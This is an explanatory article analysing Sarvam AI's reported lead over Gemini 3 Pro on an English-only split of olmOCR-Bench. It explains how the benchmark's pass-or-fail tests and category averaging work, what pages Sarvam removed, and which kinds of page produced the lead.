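# Sarvam Vision and Gemini 3 Pro on the English split of olmOCR-Bench

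## What did Sarvam AI report in February 2026?

Sarvam Vision is an AI model that turns images of documents into machine-readable text. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, India, launched it on 5 February 2026 and reported that it scored 84.3% on an English-only version of olmOCR-Bench, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (80.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (69.8%). The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, created the original benchmark, a public collection of about 1,400 PDF pages, to compare document-reading systems. Sarvam made the English-only version and ran the evaluation itself.

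The figures come from Sarvam AI's launch post, *Sarvam Vision*, which tabulates nine systems' scores on eight kinds of material, including old scans, tables and multi-column pages. The totals above are the averages of each system's eight scores. Each score is the share of automatic pass-or-fail checks that a system's output passed, so Sarvam Vision's 84.3% is not the share of words it got right. Three of the systems are general-purpose models (Gemini 3 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.2). Sarvam Vision, Mistral OCR 3, Chandra, DeepSeek OCR v2 and two versions of PaddleOCR-VL specialize in documents. Sarvam kept 1,258 of the benchmark's 1,403 PDFs to restrict the test to English.

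Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's two founders, announced the result on X. News Arena India, in *Has Sarvam AI beaten ChatGPT and Google Gemini?* (2026), dates his announcement to 5 February, the day of the launch. The news agency IANS quoted the post four days later in *India's Sarvam AI outperforms global peers in OCR, speech models*. Kumar specified that the 84.3% was a score on the "English only subset" of olmOCR-Bench, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's model.

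He made two other claims for the model at about the same time. He said Sarvam Vision scored 93.28% on the English part of OmniDocBench v1.5, another document test, and placed it close behind the best systems. He also called it the best model "by far" for Indian languages. For that claim, Sarvam had its own separate test, with 20,267 samples in the 22 languages that India's constitution lists as official. The olmOCR-Bench score is irrelevant to the claim because Sarvam had removed everything but English from that benchmark.

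### What it takes to read a document

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into text that a computer can search, copy and edit. Research began in the 1950s and the first commercial tools appeared in the late 1970s, according to *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute's paper on its own document reader. *olmOCR* describes Tesseract, which came out in 2006, as the first high-quality open-source OCR toolkit.

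Document parsing is OCR that also recovers a page's structure, including its reading order, table cells, formulas and headings. A program that reads straight across a two-column page may recognise every letter and still produce nonsense, because each line of its output mixes text from both columns. The problem is worse in tables, where a number is of little use to anyone who can't tell which row and column it came from. The Better India, an Indian news site, said everyday paperwork is harder to parse when scans are faded or crooked, forms have stamps and signatures, handwriting appears beside print, or one page contains several scripts.

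A PDF made on a computer already contains the letters, but it stores them as single characters with instructions for placing them, because the format began as a way to specify how a page should look on paper. Poznanski and colleagues illustrate this with the title of their own paper, which begins with the word "olmOCR". The file places an "o" 70.866 units across the page and 709.481 up, in a bold font of about 25 points. Separate entries place an "l" at the same height, 86.49 units across, and then an "m" at 93.57. Software has to work out from the gaps that these characters form a word, and from their size and position that the word is part of a title. It must also work out which of two blocks of text at the same height comes first.

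Scans are harder still because a scanned page is an image. The file stores only the colours of pixels, so the program has to recover the characters as well as their order.

Older document parsers handle all this with a pipeline, a chain of separate programs in which one might find the blocks of text and another read the tables. Many newer ones use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Such a model converts the page image into a sequence of numerical codes, about 1,000 per page in the Allen Institute's system. It then writes out the contents a small piece at a time, basing each piece on the image and what it has written so far. Sarvam Vision is one of these models, though Sarvam runs it with two helper modules for layout and reading order.

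A vision-language model that writes text this way can fill a gap with something plausible, because it has learned what sentences usually look like. Poznanski and colleagues saw this when they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the image of a page. It tended to finish sentences that the page left unfinished, and where the image was unclear it could make up longer passages. When they built their own model, its most common failure was to repeat the same word, line or paragraph endlessly. A program can easily catch such repetition, but an invented sentence that reads well is much harder to notice, which is one reason a benchmark has to check output against the page itself.

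The same paper makes Sarvam's result less surprising than the headlines made it seem. Sarvam Vision has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the Allen Institute's researchers had already taken a 7-billion-parameter model, trained it further on about 260,000 pages transcribed by GPT-4o, and found it as accurate at this one task as larger general-purpose models. They estimated that converting a million pages would cost $190 with their model and more than $6,200 with GPT-4o. So a year before Sarvam's launch, there was good reason to think that a small specialized model could match a large general-purpose one on documents. Sarvam's result added a case in which the specialized model beat a much newer general-purpose model, on a benchmark that neither company had written.

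### The organisations involved

The Allen Institute for AI took up document parsing because it needs text to train language models. Poznanski and colleagues estimate that PDFs could supply trillions of tokens (the word fragments these models process) that ordinary web pages do not offer. The institute built a parser to extract that text and a benchmark to compare the parser with its competitors. The institute is independent of Sarvam and Google, although its own parser competes with their systems. It wrote the tests for the pages, and Sarvam selected the English pages.

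Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about eleven weeks old when Sarvam published its comparison. *Google launches Gemini 3 with record-setting benchmarks* (Lacsina, 2025) gives the release date as 18 November 2025, and Google first offered the model as a preview. It is a general-purpose model, and Pichai, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the launch post from Google's chief executive and the heads of its AI laboratory, presented it as a system for text, images, video, audio and computer code. Most of the scores Google highlighted were for reasoning, mathematics and programming, but one of its examples involved reading documents to make a family cookbook from handwritten recipes in different languages. News Arena India repeated a rumour that Gemini 3 has nearly 2 trillion parameters, which would make it more than 600 times the size of Sarvam Vision.

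Sarvam AI is by far the youngest of the three. Kumar and Vivek Raghavan founded it in 2023. Business Today's cover story *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) describes Kumar as an adjunct faculty member at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras who previously co-founded AI4Bharat, an open-source project on AI for Indian languages. Raghavan had been chief product manager and biometric architect of Aadhaar, India's national identity system. According to Kumar, 30 to 40 people at Sarvam were working on its models in early 2026, and the company had raised $54 million.

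Sarvam grew quickly afterwards. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, reported in August that new investment had valued Sarvam at $1.51 billion and that its document systems had digitised more than 35 million pages. Customers of these systems upload PDFs or photographs of pages and get back HTML or Markdown (two common formats for structured text) with the layout and reading order preserved. Sarvam's guide for developers, also titled *Sarvam Vision*, lists 23 languages: the 22 official Indian ones and English.

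### "Sovereign" AI and the reaction in India

Sarvam introduced the model as part of its "sovereign model series", and much of the Indian coverage also used the word "sovereign", which comes from government policy. The IndiaAI Mission is a state programme of 10,370 crore rupees (about 104 billion) to develop AI in India, and Sarvam was the first start-up it supported. In April 2025 the company announced that the government had chosen it to build a national language model from scratch. Sarvam AI's *Government of India selects Sarvam to build India's sovereign Large Language Model* (2025) explains "sovereign" as built, deployed and optimised in India, on local infrastructure and by Indian developers. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, gives much the same meaning but puts more stress on reducing dependence on foreign AI.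 It puts the financial and computing support for Sarvam at 246.72 crore rupees (about 2.5 billion) and counts Sarvam among 12 organisations that the mission selected to build such models.

The April 2025 plan covered three language models but no document reader. Sarvam Vision belongs to the sovereign series because Sarvam trained it from its own 3-billion-parameter base model.

In this usage, a "sovereign" model is one that an Indian company designed and trained in India, on imported hardware. Sarvam trained its large language models on 4,096 Nvidia chips. Raghavan told Business Today that sovereignty has several layers, from energy and semiconductors up to applications, and that Sarvam works mainly on the models. About chips, he said, "We are not in that race today. We will have to import."

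The story spread partly because India opened the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi eleven days after the launch. Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) billed the event, which ran from 16 to 20 February, beforehand as the first global AI summit in the Global South. Sarvam unveiled two large language models at the summit, where the home minister, Amit Shah, held the company up as a sign that the future belongs to India. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had already written on X that Sarvam's work reflected the success of the country's AI mission.

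The result appealed to the Indian press because a local company had scored higher than Google. Attention in AI goes mostly to the United States and China, and India "has rarely been seen as a source of core AI development", according to The Pioneer's *India's Sarvam AI beats Google Gemini and ChatGPT*. Some sceptics also changed their minds, including the technology commentator Deedy Das, who had criticised Sarvam a year earlier for training small models for Indian languages. On 7 February he wrote on X, "I was wrong about Sarvam", in a post that Northeast Herald's *Not OpenAI, not Google — This Indian AI model is turning heads* (2026) reproduced. He praised the company's speech and OCR models for Indian languages, not its English score.

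Others were less enthusiastic. News Arena India answered its headline's question with both yes and no. It said Sarvam had won on a specific benchmark, but its models are not meant for the reasoning, coding or tutoring that people use ChatGPT and Gemini for. That is a fair limit on the claim, and Kumar had not claimed more than that in the post.

The more consequential mistake was leaving out the language of the tests. Business Today's *Sarvam AI unveils 'Sarvam Vision', a multilingual document intelligence model* (2026), published on the evening of the launch, said the model surpassed Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 at "document intelligence" and did not mention that any of the tests were in English. The Pioneer and Northeast Herald reported the 84.3% as a score on olmOCR-Bench but omitted Kumar's mention of an English subset, and The Pioneer printed it next to a statement that Sarvam beats Gemini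 at reading Indian languages.

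## How does olmOCR-Bench score a page, and what is its English split?

In olmOCR-Bench, a system converts one PDF page at a time to Markdown, with any formulas in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. A program then runs that page's pass-or-fail checks on the text. The system's score in each category of page is its pass rate in that category, and its overall score is the macro-average, the plain mean of the eight category scores. Sarvam Vision's category scores add up to 674.7, and dividing by eight gives its overall score of 84.3%.

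Poznanski, Rangapur and colleagues released olmOCR-Bench on 19 May 2025, three months after their own document reader. They wanted automated checks that would give the same result every time. Their paper on the reader and the benchmark, *Unlocking Trillions of Tokens in PDFs with Vision Language Models*, explains that they decided against having another language model grade the output because such graders can favour their own text.

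### One page and six kinds of test

A vision-language model usually receives the page as an image, together with written instructions. EvalScope's *olmOCR-Bench*, part of the documentation for software that runs AI benchmarks, gives one version of these instructions. EvalScope renders the page as an image whose longer side is 2,048 pixels and prompts the model for the text "as if you were reading it naturally". The model should write equations in LaTeX and tables in Markdown, leave out headers and footers, keep references and footnotes, and read any handwriting. It should not complete a sentence that runs on from the previous page, and the instructions end with "Do not hallucinate."

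Before checking a system's answer, the scoring program reduces every stretch of blank space to a single space, removes bold and italic formatting, and replaces curly quotation marks with plain ones, so the system doesn't lose points for these differences.

Suppose the page comes from a hydrology journal. It has two columns of text, the number 47 at the bottom, a small table of rainfall figures and one formula. The six kinds of test might then look like this:

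- Text present: the output must contain the sentence "The gauge at Mill Creek froze on 3 January." Each test sets how many characters may differ. If it allows two, a system that misreads one letter still passes, and so does a system that turns the 3 into an 8.
- Text absent: "47" must not appear in the last 20 characters of the output, because the page number isn't part of the article. It may appear earlier, for instance as a rainfall figure.
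- Reading order: the last sentence of the left column must come before the first sentence of the right column.
- Table cells: the output must contain a table in which the cell "112" has "Mill Creek" to its left and "January" above it.
- Formula rendering: the page has the formula Q = kA², so some formula in the output must show the same symbols in the same arrangement, with the 2 above and to the right of the A. An output of "Q = kA2" fails.
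- Robustness: the output must contain some letters or digits. It must not end in a long run of the same words, and it must not contain Chinese or Japanese characters or emoji.

The most elaborate test is for formulas. The scoring program draws the reference formula with KaTeX, software that displays LaTeX in a web browser, and records a box around each symbol. It then searches the output for a formula whose symbols have the same relative positions, so the LaTeX code itself doesn't have to match. For tables, the program accepts either Markdown or HTML, but many table tests depend on cells that span several rows or columns, which only HTML can represent.

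Real pages are tested on fewer things than the invented one. Apart from the robustness check, which every page gets, a page from a mathematics paper has only formula tests, a multi-column page has only reading-order tests, and so on. A system could therefore garble a table on a multi-column page without lowering its score. Old scans are the only category that mixes several kinds of test.

EvalScope's sample page from the benchmark is a Spanish official notice in the headers-and-footers category. Its two tests check only that the output leaves out certain text, not whether the system transcribed the notice. The first text is a line with a certificate's web address, and the second is a footer naming the agency near Valencia that keeps the document. The tests allow differences of two and four characters respectively.

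### Why pass or fail?

Many document benchmarks instead use edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn a system's output into a reference transcription, often scaled to the length of the text. A lower figure is supposed to mean a better transcription. *The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026) gives two examples in which the output with the worse edit distance is the correct one.

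In their first example, the reference is a small table with columns for a model's name, size and score. One row, for a model called moOCR, has a blank size and a score of 0.4. Model A makes the heading cells bold one at a time, whereas the reference HTML makes the whole row bold. The two tables look identical on screen, but the difference in code gives model A an edit distance of 32.08. Model B keeps the code almost unchanged but puts the 0.4 in the size column, so anyone reading its table would take moOCR's score for its size. Model B's edit distance is only 3.70, but it fails the unit test, which model A passes.

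Their formula example contains an x with a bar over it. Model A's LaTeX has extra braces and a different command for the bar, which brings its edit distance to 37.84, but KaTeX renders the formula correctly. Model B's LaTeX matches the reference almost character for character, with an edit distance of 9.33. Its only error is marking the x as ordinary text, so the symbol no longer matches the original. Model A again passes the unit test, and model B fails it.

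Edit distance also works poorly for elements that have no fixed place in the reading order. *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) gives the example of a floating caption, which a transcriber could reasonably put before or after the passage beside it. A unit test can require that the caption not separate the two halves of the passage, so both placements pass. Edit distance compares the output with a reference that contains only one placement, so it heavily penalizes a system that chooses the other. It may even give partial credit to a system that makes the real mistake of putting the caption in the middle of the passage.

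These examples make a good case against using edit distance to score tables, formulas and floating text. The case is weaker for plain paragraphs, where two correct transcriptions should be nearly identical, so counting wrong characters makes sense.

Pass-or-fail tests can miss errors and reject correct answers. On average, an arXiv page has between five and six tests and a headers-and-footers page has fewer than three, so most errors on a page can go unnoticed. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) examines 440 arXiv formula tests that its model failed. In 143 of them, the model's formula rendered the same as the reference but used a form of LaTeX that the test did not accept.

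The Allen Institute also chose such tests because its developers could add one whenever users of their reader found a new kind of failure, and see at once whether a new version had fixed it. They later used automatically generated tests of the same kind as rewards in training.

### Where the pages came from

The institute collected seven kinds of page that early versions of its own OCR model often got wrong. A commercial language model drafted the tests for most of these kinds, and people then checked the drafts. The institute also removed any document whose web address appeared in its OCR model's training data.

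Three of the categories come from the institute's collection of 240 million PDFs, which it had gathered by crawling public websites:

- For tables, the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to pick out pages with tables and to describe how randomly chosen cells related to one another. They reviewed each description by hand before it became a test.
- For headers and footers, they used a layout-detection program, DocLayout-YOLO, to find the parts of each page that a reader would skip. They blanked out everything else and had Gemini 2.0 Flash read what was left. Each snippet became a text that the output must not contain.
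- For multi-column pages, they looked through the collection for suitable layouts and used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to convert each page to HTML. They took pairs of passages from the HTML, checked their order by hand and kept to simple blocks of prose, with no formulas or superscripts.

The old material comes from two public archives. The Library of Congress supplied historical letters and typewritten documents that people had already transcribed. A script turned sentences from those transcriptions into reading-order tests, and the researchers wrote further tests to check that the output omits headers and footers. The researchers also chose pages full of formulas from public-domain mathematics textbooks in the Internet Archive and annotated each formula themselves.

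The "long tiny text" pages, such as dictionary pages and reference lists in small print, also come from the Internet Archive. In the institute's 2025 paper, Poznanski and colleagues wrote that Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the tests for these pages, and AllenAI's *olmOCR-bench*, the institute's page for the dataset, names the same model. In the 2026 paper, however, Poznanski and colleagues credit GPT-4o. Both papers report that people verified the results.

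The largest category is recent papers from the mathematics section of arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work. Authors upload the LaTeX source with the PDF, so the correct code for every formula already exists. The researchers ran their own reader on the papers and matched its output to the source to find each formula's page. They dropped formulas that relied on an author's private abbreviations, split long multi-part equations into separate tests, and kept only what KaTeX could draw. This took much less work than annotating textbooks by hand, which helps explain why the benchmark has 2,927 tests on arXiv papers and 458 on old mathematics.

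### Eight scores from seven kinds of page

Results tables have an eighth column, "Base", which combines the robustness checks from all the other categories, one for each PDF. It has no pages of its own.

The benchmark needs these checks because a system can pass a text-absent test by writing nothing. Qwen 2 VL, an older open model from Alibaba, came close to doing that in the 2025 results from Poznanski and colleagues. It passed 88.9% of the headers-and-footers tests but only 8.3% of the multi-column tests. Its Base score was 55.5%, so its output was empty, repetitive or in the wrong script on nearly half the pages.

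Most current systems score above 98% on Base, so it adds about 12 points to each of their totals and narrows the gaps between them. Sarvam Vision's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about four points in the published totals and would be nearly five without Base. A capable model occasionally scores much lower on Base, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with 82.1% in the institute's 2026 results.

The scoring rule itself is short. If a system passes *p* of the *n* tests in a category, its category score is 100 × *p*/*n*, and

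overall score = (sum of the eight category scores) / 8.

Every category therefore contributes at most 12.5 points, however many tests it has. On Sarvam's English split, 458 tests on 36 pages of old mathematics count for as much as 2,917 tests on 521 pages from arXiv. Reading 46 more formulas correctly would raise a system's total by about 1.25 points if they were from the old pages, but by 0.2 if they were from arXiv. The difference is greater per page, with an average old textbook page worth about 0.35 points and an average arXiv page about 0.02.

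Poznanski and colleagues weighted each kind of page equally because they had struggled to find and check enough cases for some kinds, and they "roughly feel" that each kind calls for an important ability. That is a judgement, but counting every test equally would also be hard to defend. Formulas from arXiv make up 45% of the English split's 6,483 category tests, so the benchmark would then mostly measure how well a system reads modern mathematics. The drawback of weighting each kind of page equally is that a few dozen pages can move the total noticeably.

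The choice of average matters most for systems with uneven abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 57.8% in the institute's first set of results. Counting every test equally, including the robustness checks, lowers that to about 54%, because the model did badly on the numerous arXiv formulas. EvalScope averages its headline score over pages and covers only the five categories without mathematics, so its documentation recommends a separate macro-average for comparison with official results.

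The institute also publishes a margin of error, which it estimates by redrawing the sample at random 10,000 times and measuring how much the total varies. The margin is about one point either way for most systems. Sarvam's table doesn't include margins of error.

### What Sarvam removed

The Allen Institute lists English as olmOCR-Bench's only language, and Poznanski and colleagues called it "our English-language OCR benchmark" in October 2025. But the Spanish notice in EvalScope's documentation shows that the benchmark isn't entirely English, and Sarvam's filtering suggests that about a tenth of the PDFs are in other languages.

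Sarvam published its filtered version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, under the title *olmOCR-bench (English Only)*. The accompanying card gives these counts before and after filtering:

| Category | Kind of test | PDFs, full set | PDFs, English split | Tests, full set | Tests, English split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and footers | Text absent | 266 | 190 | 760 | 520 |
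| Multi-column | Reading order | 231 | 182 | 884 | 691 |
| Tables | Table cells | 188 | 169 | 1,022 | 929 |
| arXiv mathematics | Formulas | 522 | 521 | 2,927 | 2,917 |
| Old scans | Text present, text absent, reading order | 98 | 98 | 526 | 526 |
| Old mathematics scans | Formulas | 36 | 36 | 458 | 458 |
| Long tiny text | Text present | 62 | 62 | 442 | 442 |
| Total | | 1,403 | 1,258 | 7,019 | 6,483 |

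Sarvam removed 145 PDFs: 76 from headers and footers, 49 from multi-column pages, 19 from tables and one from arXiv. All but the last come from the three categories that the institute drew from its web crawl. This makes sense, because a crawl of public websites picks up documents in many languages, while the Library of Congress letters and Internet Archive pages were all in English. The institute had used language-detection software to keep other languages out of its training data, but some non-English documents evidently got into the benchmark.

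The robustness checks don't appear in these counts. With one for each PDF, they would add another 1,258 to the split.

The card shows that Sarvam AI kept 1,258 of the 1,403 samples when it restricted the test to English. Its launch post misleadingly says that it "filtered out 1,258 samples out of 1,403 total samples", which, read literally, would leave only 145 pages.

A smaller discrepancy is that the Allen Institute counts 7,010 tests in the original benchmark and Sarvam counts 7,019. Sarvam's figure matches the released files, where EvalScope also found 7,019 tests, as did *Dataset Card for olmocr-bench* by Voxel51, a company that makes software for browsing image collections. The nine extra tests, seven on headers and footers and two on tables, are too few to affect any comparison.

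Removing other languages is reasonable for a company that wants to make a claim about English. It also avoids a problem with the robustness check, which would fail a perfect transcription of a Japanese page for containing Japanese characters. *Falcon Perception* (2026) also dropped non-English documents from the benchmark. But "English only" does not by itself define a fixed set of pages, because two groups may treat a bilingual page or a table of numbers differently. Sarvam's card gives the counts but not the rule that produced them, and the launch post refers readers to a code repository for the details of the evaluation.

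The categories are weighted equally, so the filter did not change any category's share of the total score. It removed almost a third of the header and footer tests, but that category still makes up an eighth of the score, so each remaining test counts for nearly 50% more than before.

### Split scores and full-benchmark scores

The English split and the full benchmark use different sets of pages, so a small gap between scores on the two is hard to interpret. For Chandra, one of the specialized systems in Sarvam's comparison, its developers reported 83.1% on the full benchmark with version 0.1.0. Sarvam's published category scores for Chandra on the English split average 82.0%, but Sarvam didn't give a version number.

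| Category | PDFs removed by Sarvam | Full benchmark, developers' figures | English split, Sarvam's figures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and footers | 76 | 90.8 | 88.8 | −2.0 |
| Multi-column | 49 | 81.2 | 82.9 | +1.7 |
| Tables | 19 | 88.0 | 88.2 | +0.2 |
| arXiv mathematics | 1 | 82.2 | 81.4 | −0.8 |
| Old scans | 0 | 50.4 | 49.2 | −1.2 |
| Old mathematics scans | 0 | 80.3 | 73.6 | −6.7 |
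| Long tiny text | 0 | 92.3 | 91.9 | −0.4 |
| Base | 145 | 99.9 | 99.8 | −0.1 |
| Mean | | 83.1 | 82.0 | −1.2 |

More than two-thirds of the drop in Chandra's total comes from old mathematics, a category from which Sarvam's filter removed nothing. Both figures for that category should therefore cover the same 458 tests on the same 36 pages, yet Chandra passed about 31 fewer of them in Sarvam's table. The runs must have differed in some other way, such as the version of Chandra, its settings, how the pages were converted to images, or the scoring code, but the published figures don't show which.

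PaddleOCR-VL shows a similar pattern. Its developers reported 80.0% on the full benchmark, and the scores in Sarvam's table average 79.2%. The largest drops are in long tiny text (from 85.7% to 80.8%) and old mathematics (from 71.0% to 66.4%), two categories that the filter didn't change. Its multi-column score rose by 2.6 points and Chandra's by 1.7. The filter may well explain those rises, since systems built mainly for English could find the 49 removed pages harder than the rest.

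Sarvam Vision's lead over Chandra depends on which Chandra score is used. The lead is about one point over the 83.1% from Chandra's developers, which is roughly the size of the benchmark's margin of error, and more than two points in Sarvam's own table. The comparison in Sarvam's table has the advantage of using the same pages for both systems, but it is reliable only if Sarvam ran Chandra as well as its developers did.

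A model's score can vary by far more than this between runs, even when one laboratory does all the testing. The Allen Institute gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 VL 31.5% on the full benchmark in 2025, but Poznanski and colleagues list the same model at 61.3% in the 2026 paper.

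## Which kinds of page produced the lead over Gemini 3 Pro?

Recent mathematics papers and pages with headers and footers produced most of the lead. Sarvam Vision scored 15.9 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the papers and 12.3 points higher on the headers and footers. The two models were close on the other six scores, and Gemini 3 Pro was ahead on old mathematics textbooks.

The category scores below come from Sarvam AI. The last two columns are calculated from those scores and the test counts in *olmOCR-bench (English Only)*.

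| Category | Sarvam Vision | Gemini 3 Pro | Difference | Difference in tests passed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv mathematics | 86.5 | 70.6 | +15.9 | +464 |
| Headers and footers | 96.3 | 84.0 | +12.3 | +64 |
| Tables | 88.3 | 84.9 | +3.4 | +32 |
| Multi-column | 82.2 | 79.2 | +3.0 | +21 |
| Old scans | 49.8 | 47.5 | +2.3 | +12 |
| Long tiny text | 91.0 | 90.3 | +0.7 | +3 |
| Base | 99.6 | 99.8 | −0.2 | −3 |
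| Old mathematics scans | 81.0 | 84.9 | −3.9 | −18 |
| Sum | 674.7 | 641.2 | +33.5 | |
| Sum divided by eight | 84.34 | 80.15 | +4.19 | |

Two categories, arXiv mathematics and headers/footers, account for about 3.5 points of Sarvam Vision's 4.2-point overall lead. On the other six categories, Sarvam Vision averages 82.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 81.1%.

Gemini 3 Pro could not have caught up with Sarvam Vision by improving in only one of the two categories. Even a perfect score on the arXiv papers would have raised its total to 83.8%, still half a point behind.

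### Formulas in new papers and old textbooks

An arXiv test requires the whole formula to render correctly, so one wrong subscript fails it. Sarvam Vision failed about 394 of the 2,917 tests and Gemini 3 Pro about 858.

A model can fail because it misread a symbol, skipped the formula, or wrote correct mathematics in a form that the scoring program could not draw or match. The last of these explains about a third of OCRia-1's failures on arXiv.

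Gemini 3 Pro's scores on old textbooks suggest that misreading was not its main problem. It passed 84.9% of the tests on the textbooks, which are scans of aged print, but only 70.6% on arXiv papers, which are sharp, computer-made PDFs. The benchmark checks formulas the same way in both, so a model that had trouble recognising mathematical symbols should have done worse on the scans.

Sarvam Vision and the five other specialized systems in Sarvam's table all scored higher on research papers than on textbooks, while all three general-purpose models scored higher on textbooks. The papers may contain harder notation, but that can't fully explain why the general-purpose models did worse on them, since the specialized systems did better. Poznanski and colleagues at the Allen Institute also report higher textbook scores for OpenAI's older models, with GPT-4o at 53.1% on the papers and 75.3% on the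 textbooks.

Training may partly explain this difference. Sarvam's training data included scientific literature, and the Allen Institute used arXiv pages to train its own OCR model to write formulas. Such training can teach a model which forms of LaTeX the scoring program accepts, as well as how to read the page. A general-purpose model has to infer the expected form from its instructions, and might, for instance, write a short inline formula as ordinary characters.

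Changing the transcriptions a model is trained on can change its arXiv score a lot while hardly moving its score on old textbooks. Poznanski and colleagues trained one version of their reader on each of two sets of transcribed pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o transcribed the older set. For the newer set, they used GPT-4.1, marked equations more consistently and switched tables to HTML. The version trained on the newer set scored 70.8% on arXiv papers, down from 78.6% with the older set, but its score on old textbooks fell only from 79.9% to 79.3%. Several things changed at once, so the experiment doesn't identify which one caused the arXiv drop. That drop is half as large as the gap between Sarvam Vision and Gemini 3 Pro.

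Google's earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar weakness. In early results from AllenAI, it scored 32.1% on the papers and 56.3% on the textbooks when given only the page image. Adding text extracted from the PDF raised its score on the papers to 54.5% but made almost no difference on the textbooks, since scans often contain no stored text.

A test by Nanonets, which sells its own document-reading models, reversed the pattern. Nanonets ran Gemini 3 Pro on the full benchmark, where the formula pages are almost identical to those in Sarvam's split, and reported 87.1% on the papers and 75.1% on the textbooks. The 87.1% is slightly higher than Sarvam Vision's own score on the papers. These figures need some caution, though, because Nanonets has published two different totals for Gemini 3 Pro on this benchmark, 67.7% and, in its *Intelligent Document Processing Leaderboard*, 77.7%.

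*IndicOCR* (Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, 2026) reports that Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did well, scoring 90.5% on the papers in an English subset of the benchmark. The most likely explanation for Gemini 3 Pro's low arXiv score is therefore the way it wrote formulas in Sarvam's run, perhaps because of the prompt or settings. Confirming this would require comparing its failed answers with the pages.

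### Leaving out headers and footers

The header and footer tests check only that the text is missing from the output, so a system that garbles a journal's name badly enough can pass. Gemini 3 Pro failed about 83 of these 520 tests and Sarvam Vision about 19, so the difference mainly shows that Gemini included more unwanted text.

Software that identifies the parts of a page before reading them has an advantage in this category. IndicOCR, a document reader from Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, first finds the blocks on a page and by default skips those it labels as running headers or footers. It scored 92.9% in this category with a reading model of only 0.8 billion parameters. Sarvam Vision also uses a layout module, whereas a general-purpose model given a whole page must itself determine which text to omit.

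Gemini 3 Pro's score on headers and footers varies even more between tests than its arXiv score. Nanonets reported 26.7%, while Sarvam reported 84.0%. Sarvam's removal of non-English pages cannot explain the gap, because even if Gemini had failed all 240 of the removed tests, Sarvam's result would imply about 57% on the full category. The instructions may matter a great deal, because a model can't be expected to leave out page numbers unless it is told to. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 82.9% in the *IndicOCR* comparison, so the newer model's improvement on formulas did not extend to headers and footers.

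The importance of this part of the lead depends on how the text will be used. The Allen Institute wanted continuous prose for training language models, and a journal title in the middle of a sentence would interrupt it. LlamaIndex, which sells a competing document parser, objects in its *OlmOCR-Bench Review* that many users want to keep headers. When a program searches a large collection for passages to give a language model, the header may be the only thing on a page that identifies the document. For users who need headers, Sarvam Vision's 12.3-point advantage matters little and could even be a drawback.

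### The smaller differences

Sarvam Vision's leads on tables and multi-column pages amount to about 53 tests out of 1,620. LlamaIndex points out that these tests check only small parts of a page's structure, such as whether one cell is above another or one passage comes before another. A system could pass them and still lose part of a table, so the higher scores are modest evidence that Sarvam Vision preserves structure better.

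LlamaIndex also warns that tests drafted by a language model can favour systems trained on that model's output. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the table tests, so any such bias would more likely have helped Gemini 3 Pro than Sarvam Vision, yet Gemini 3 Pro passed fewer of them.

Both models passed fewer than half of the 526 tests on old letters and typewritten documents, where Sarvam Vision passed about 12 more than Gemini 3 Pro. On long tiny text, Sarvam Vision passed about three more of the 442 tests.

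### How the weighting affects the lead

Counting every test equally would more than double Sarvam Vision's lead. Excluding the robustness checks, Sarvam Vision passed about 84.0% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro about 75.1%. The official scoring rule narrowed the lead because it gives much less weight to arXiv papers, where Sarvam Vision was furthest ahead.

Removing either of the two decisive categories would also change it, as these calculations from Sarvam's figures show:

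| Method of averaging | Sarvam Vision | Gemini 3 Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official mean of eight categories | 84.3 | 80.2 | 4.2 |
| Every test equal, without Base | 84.0 | 75.1 | 8.9 |
| Mean without headers and footers | 82.6 | 79.6 | 3.0 |
| Mean without arXiv mathematics | 84.0 | 81.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean without either | 82.0 | 81.1 | 0.9 |

Sarvam Vision stays ahead in every row. Giving more weight to old mathematics would help Gemini 3 Pro, but the two models would tie only if that category counted almost ten times as much as each of the others.

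### Could the lead be due to chance?

A different sample of pages would have given both models somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. If the tests were independent of one another, the standard error of a model's overall score would be

SE = (1/8) × √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share of tests passed in a category, *n* is the number of tests in it, and Σ means adding up the results for all eight categories. For Sarvam Vision on old mathematics, the calculation is 0.81 × 0.19 / 458, or about 0.00034. The eight results add up to 0.00143. Taking the square root and dividing by eight gives 0.0047, or 0.47 percentage points.

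The 95% margin, 1.96 standard errors either way, is ±0.9 points for Sarvam Vision and ±1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both are close to the ±0.9 that Poznanski and colleagues list for Chandra. Old scans and old mathematics contribute more than half of Sarvam Vision's variance because they have few tests and the pass rate on old scans is close to 50%, where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest.

If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.47² + 0.51²), or about 0.70 points. The 4.2-point lead then has a margin of ±1.4 points, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

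But the tests are not independent. The 458 tests on old mathematics average almost 13 to a page. If a page is badly faded, or a model gets stuck repeating one line, many of that page's tests are likely to fail together. The 458 results therefore contain less information than results from 458 separate pages would.

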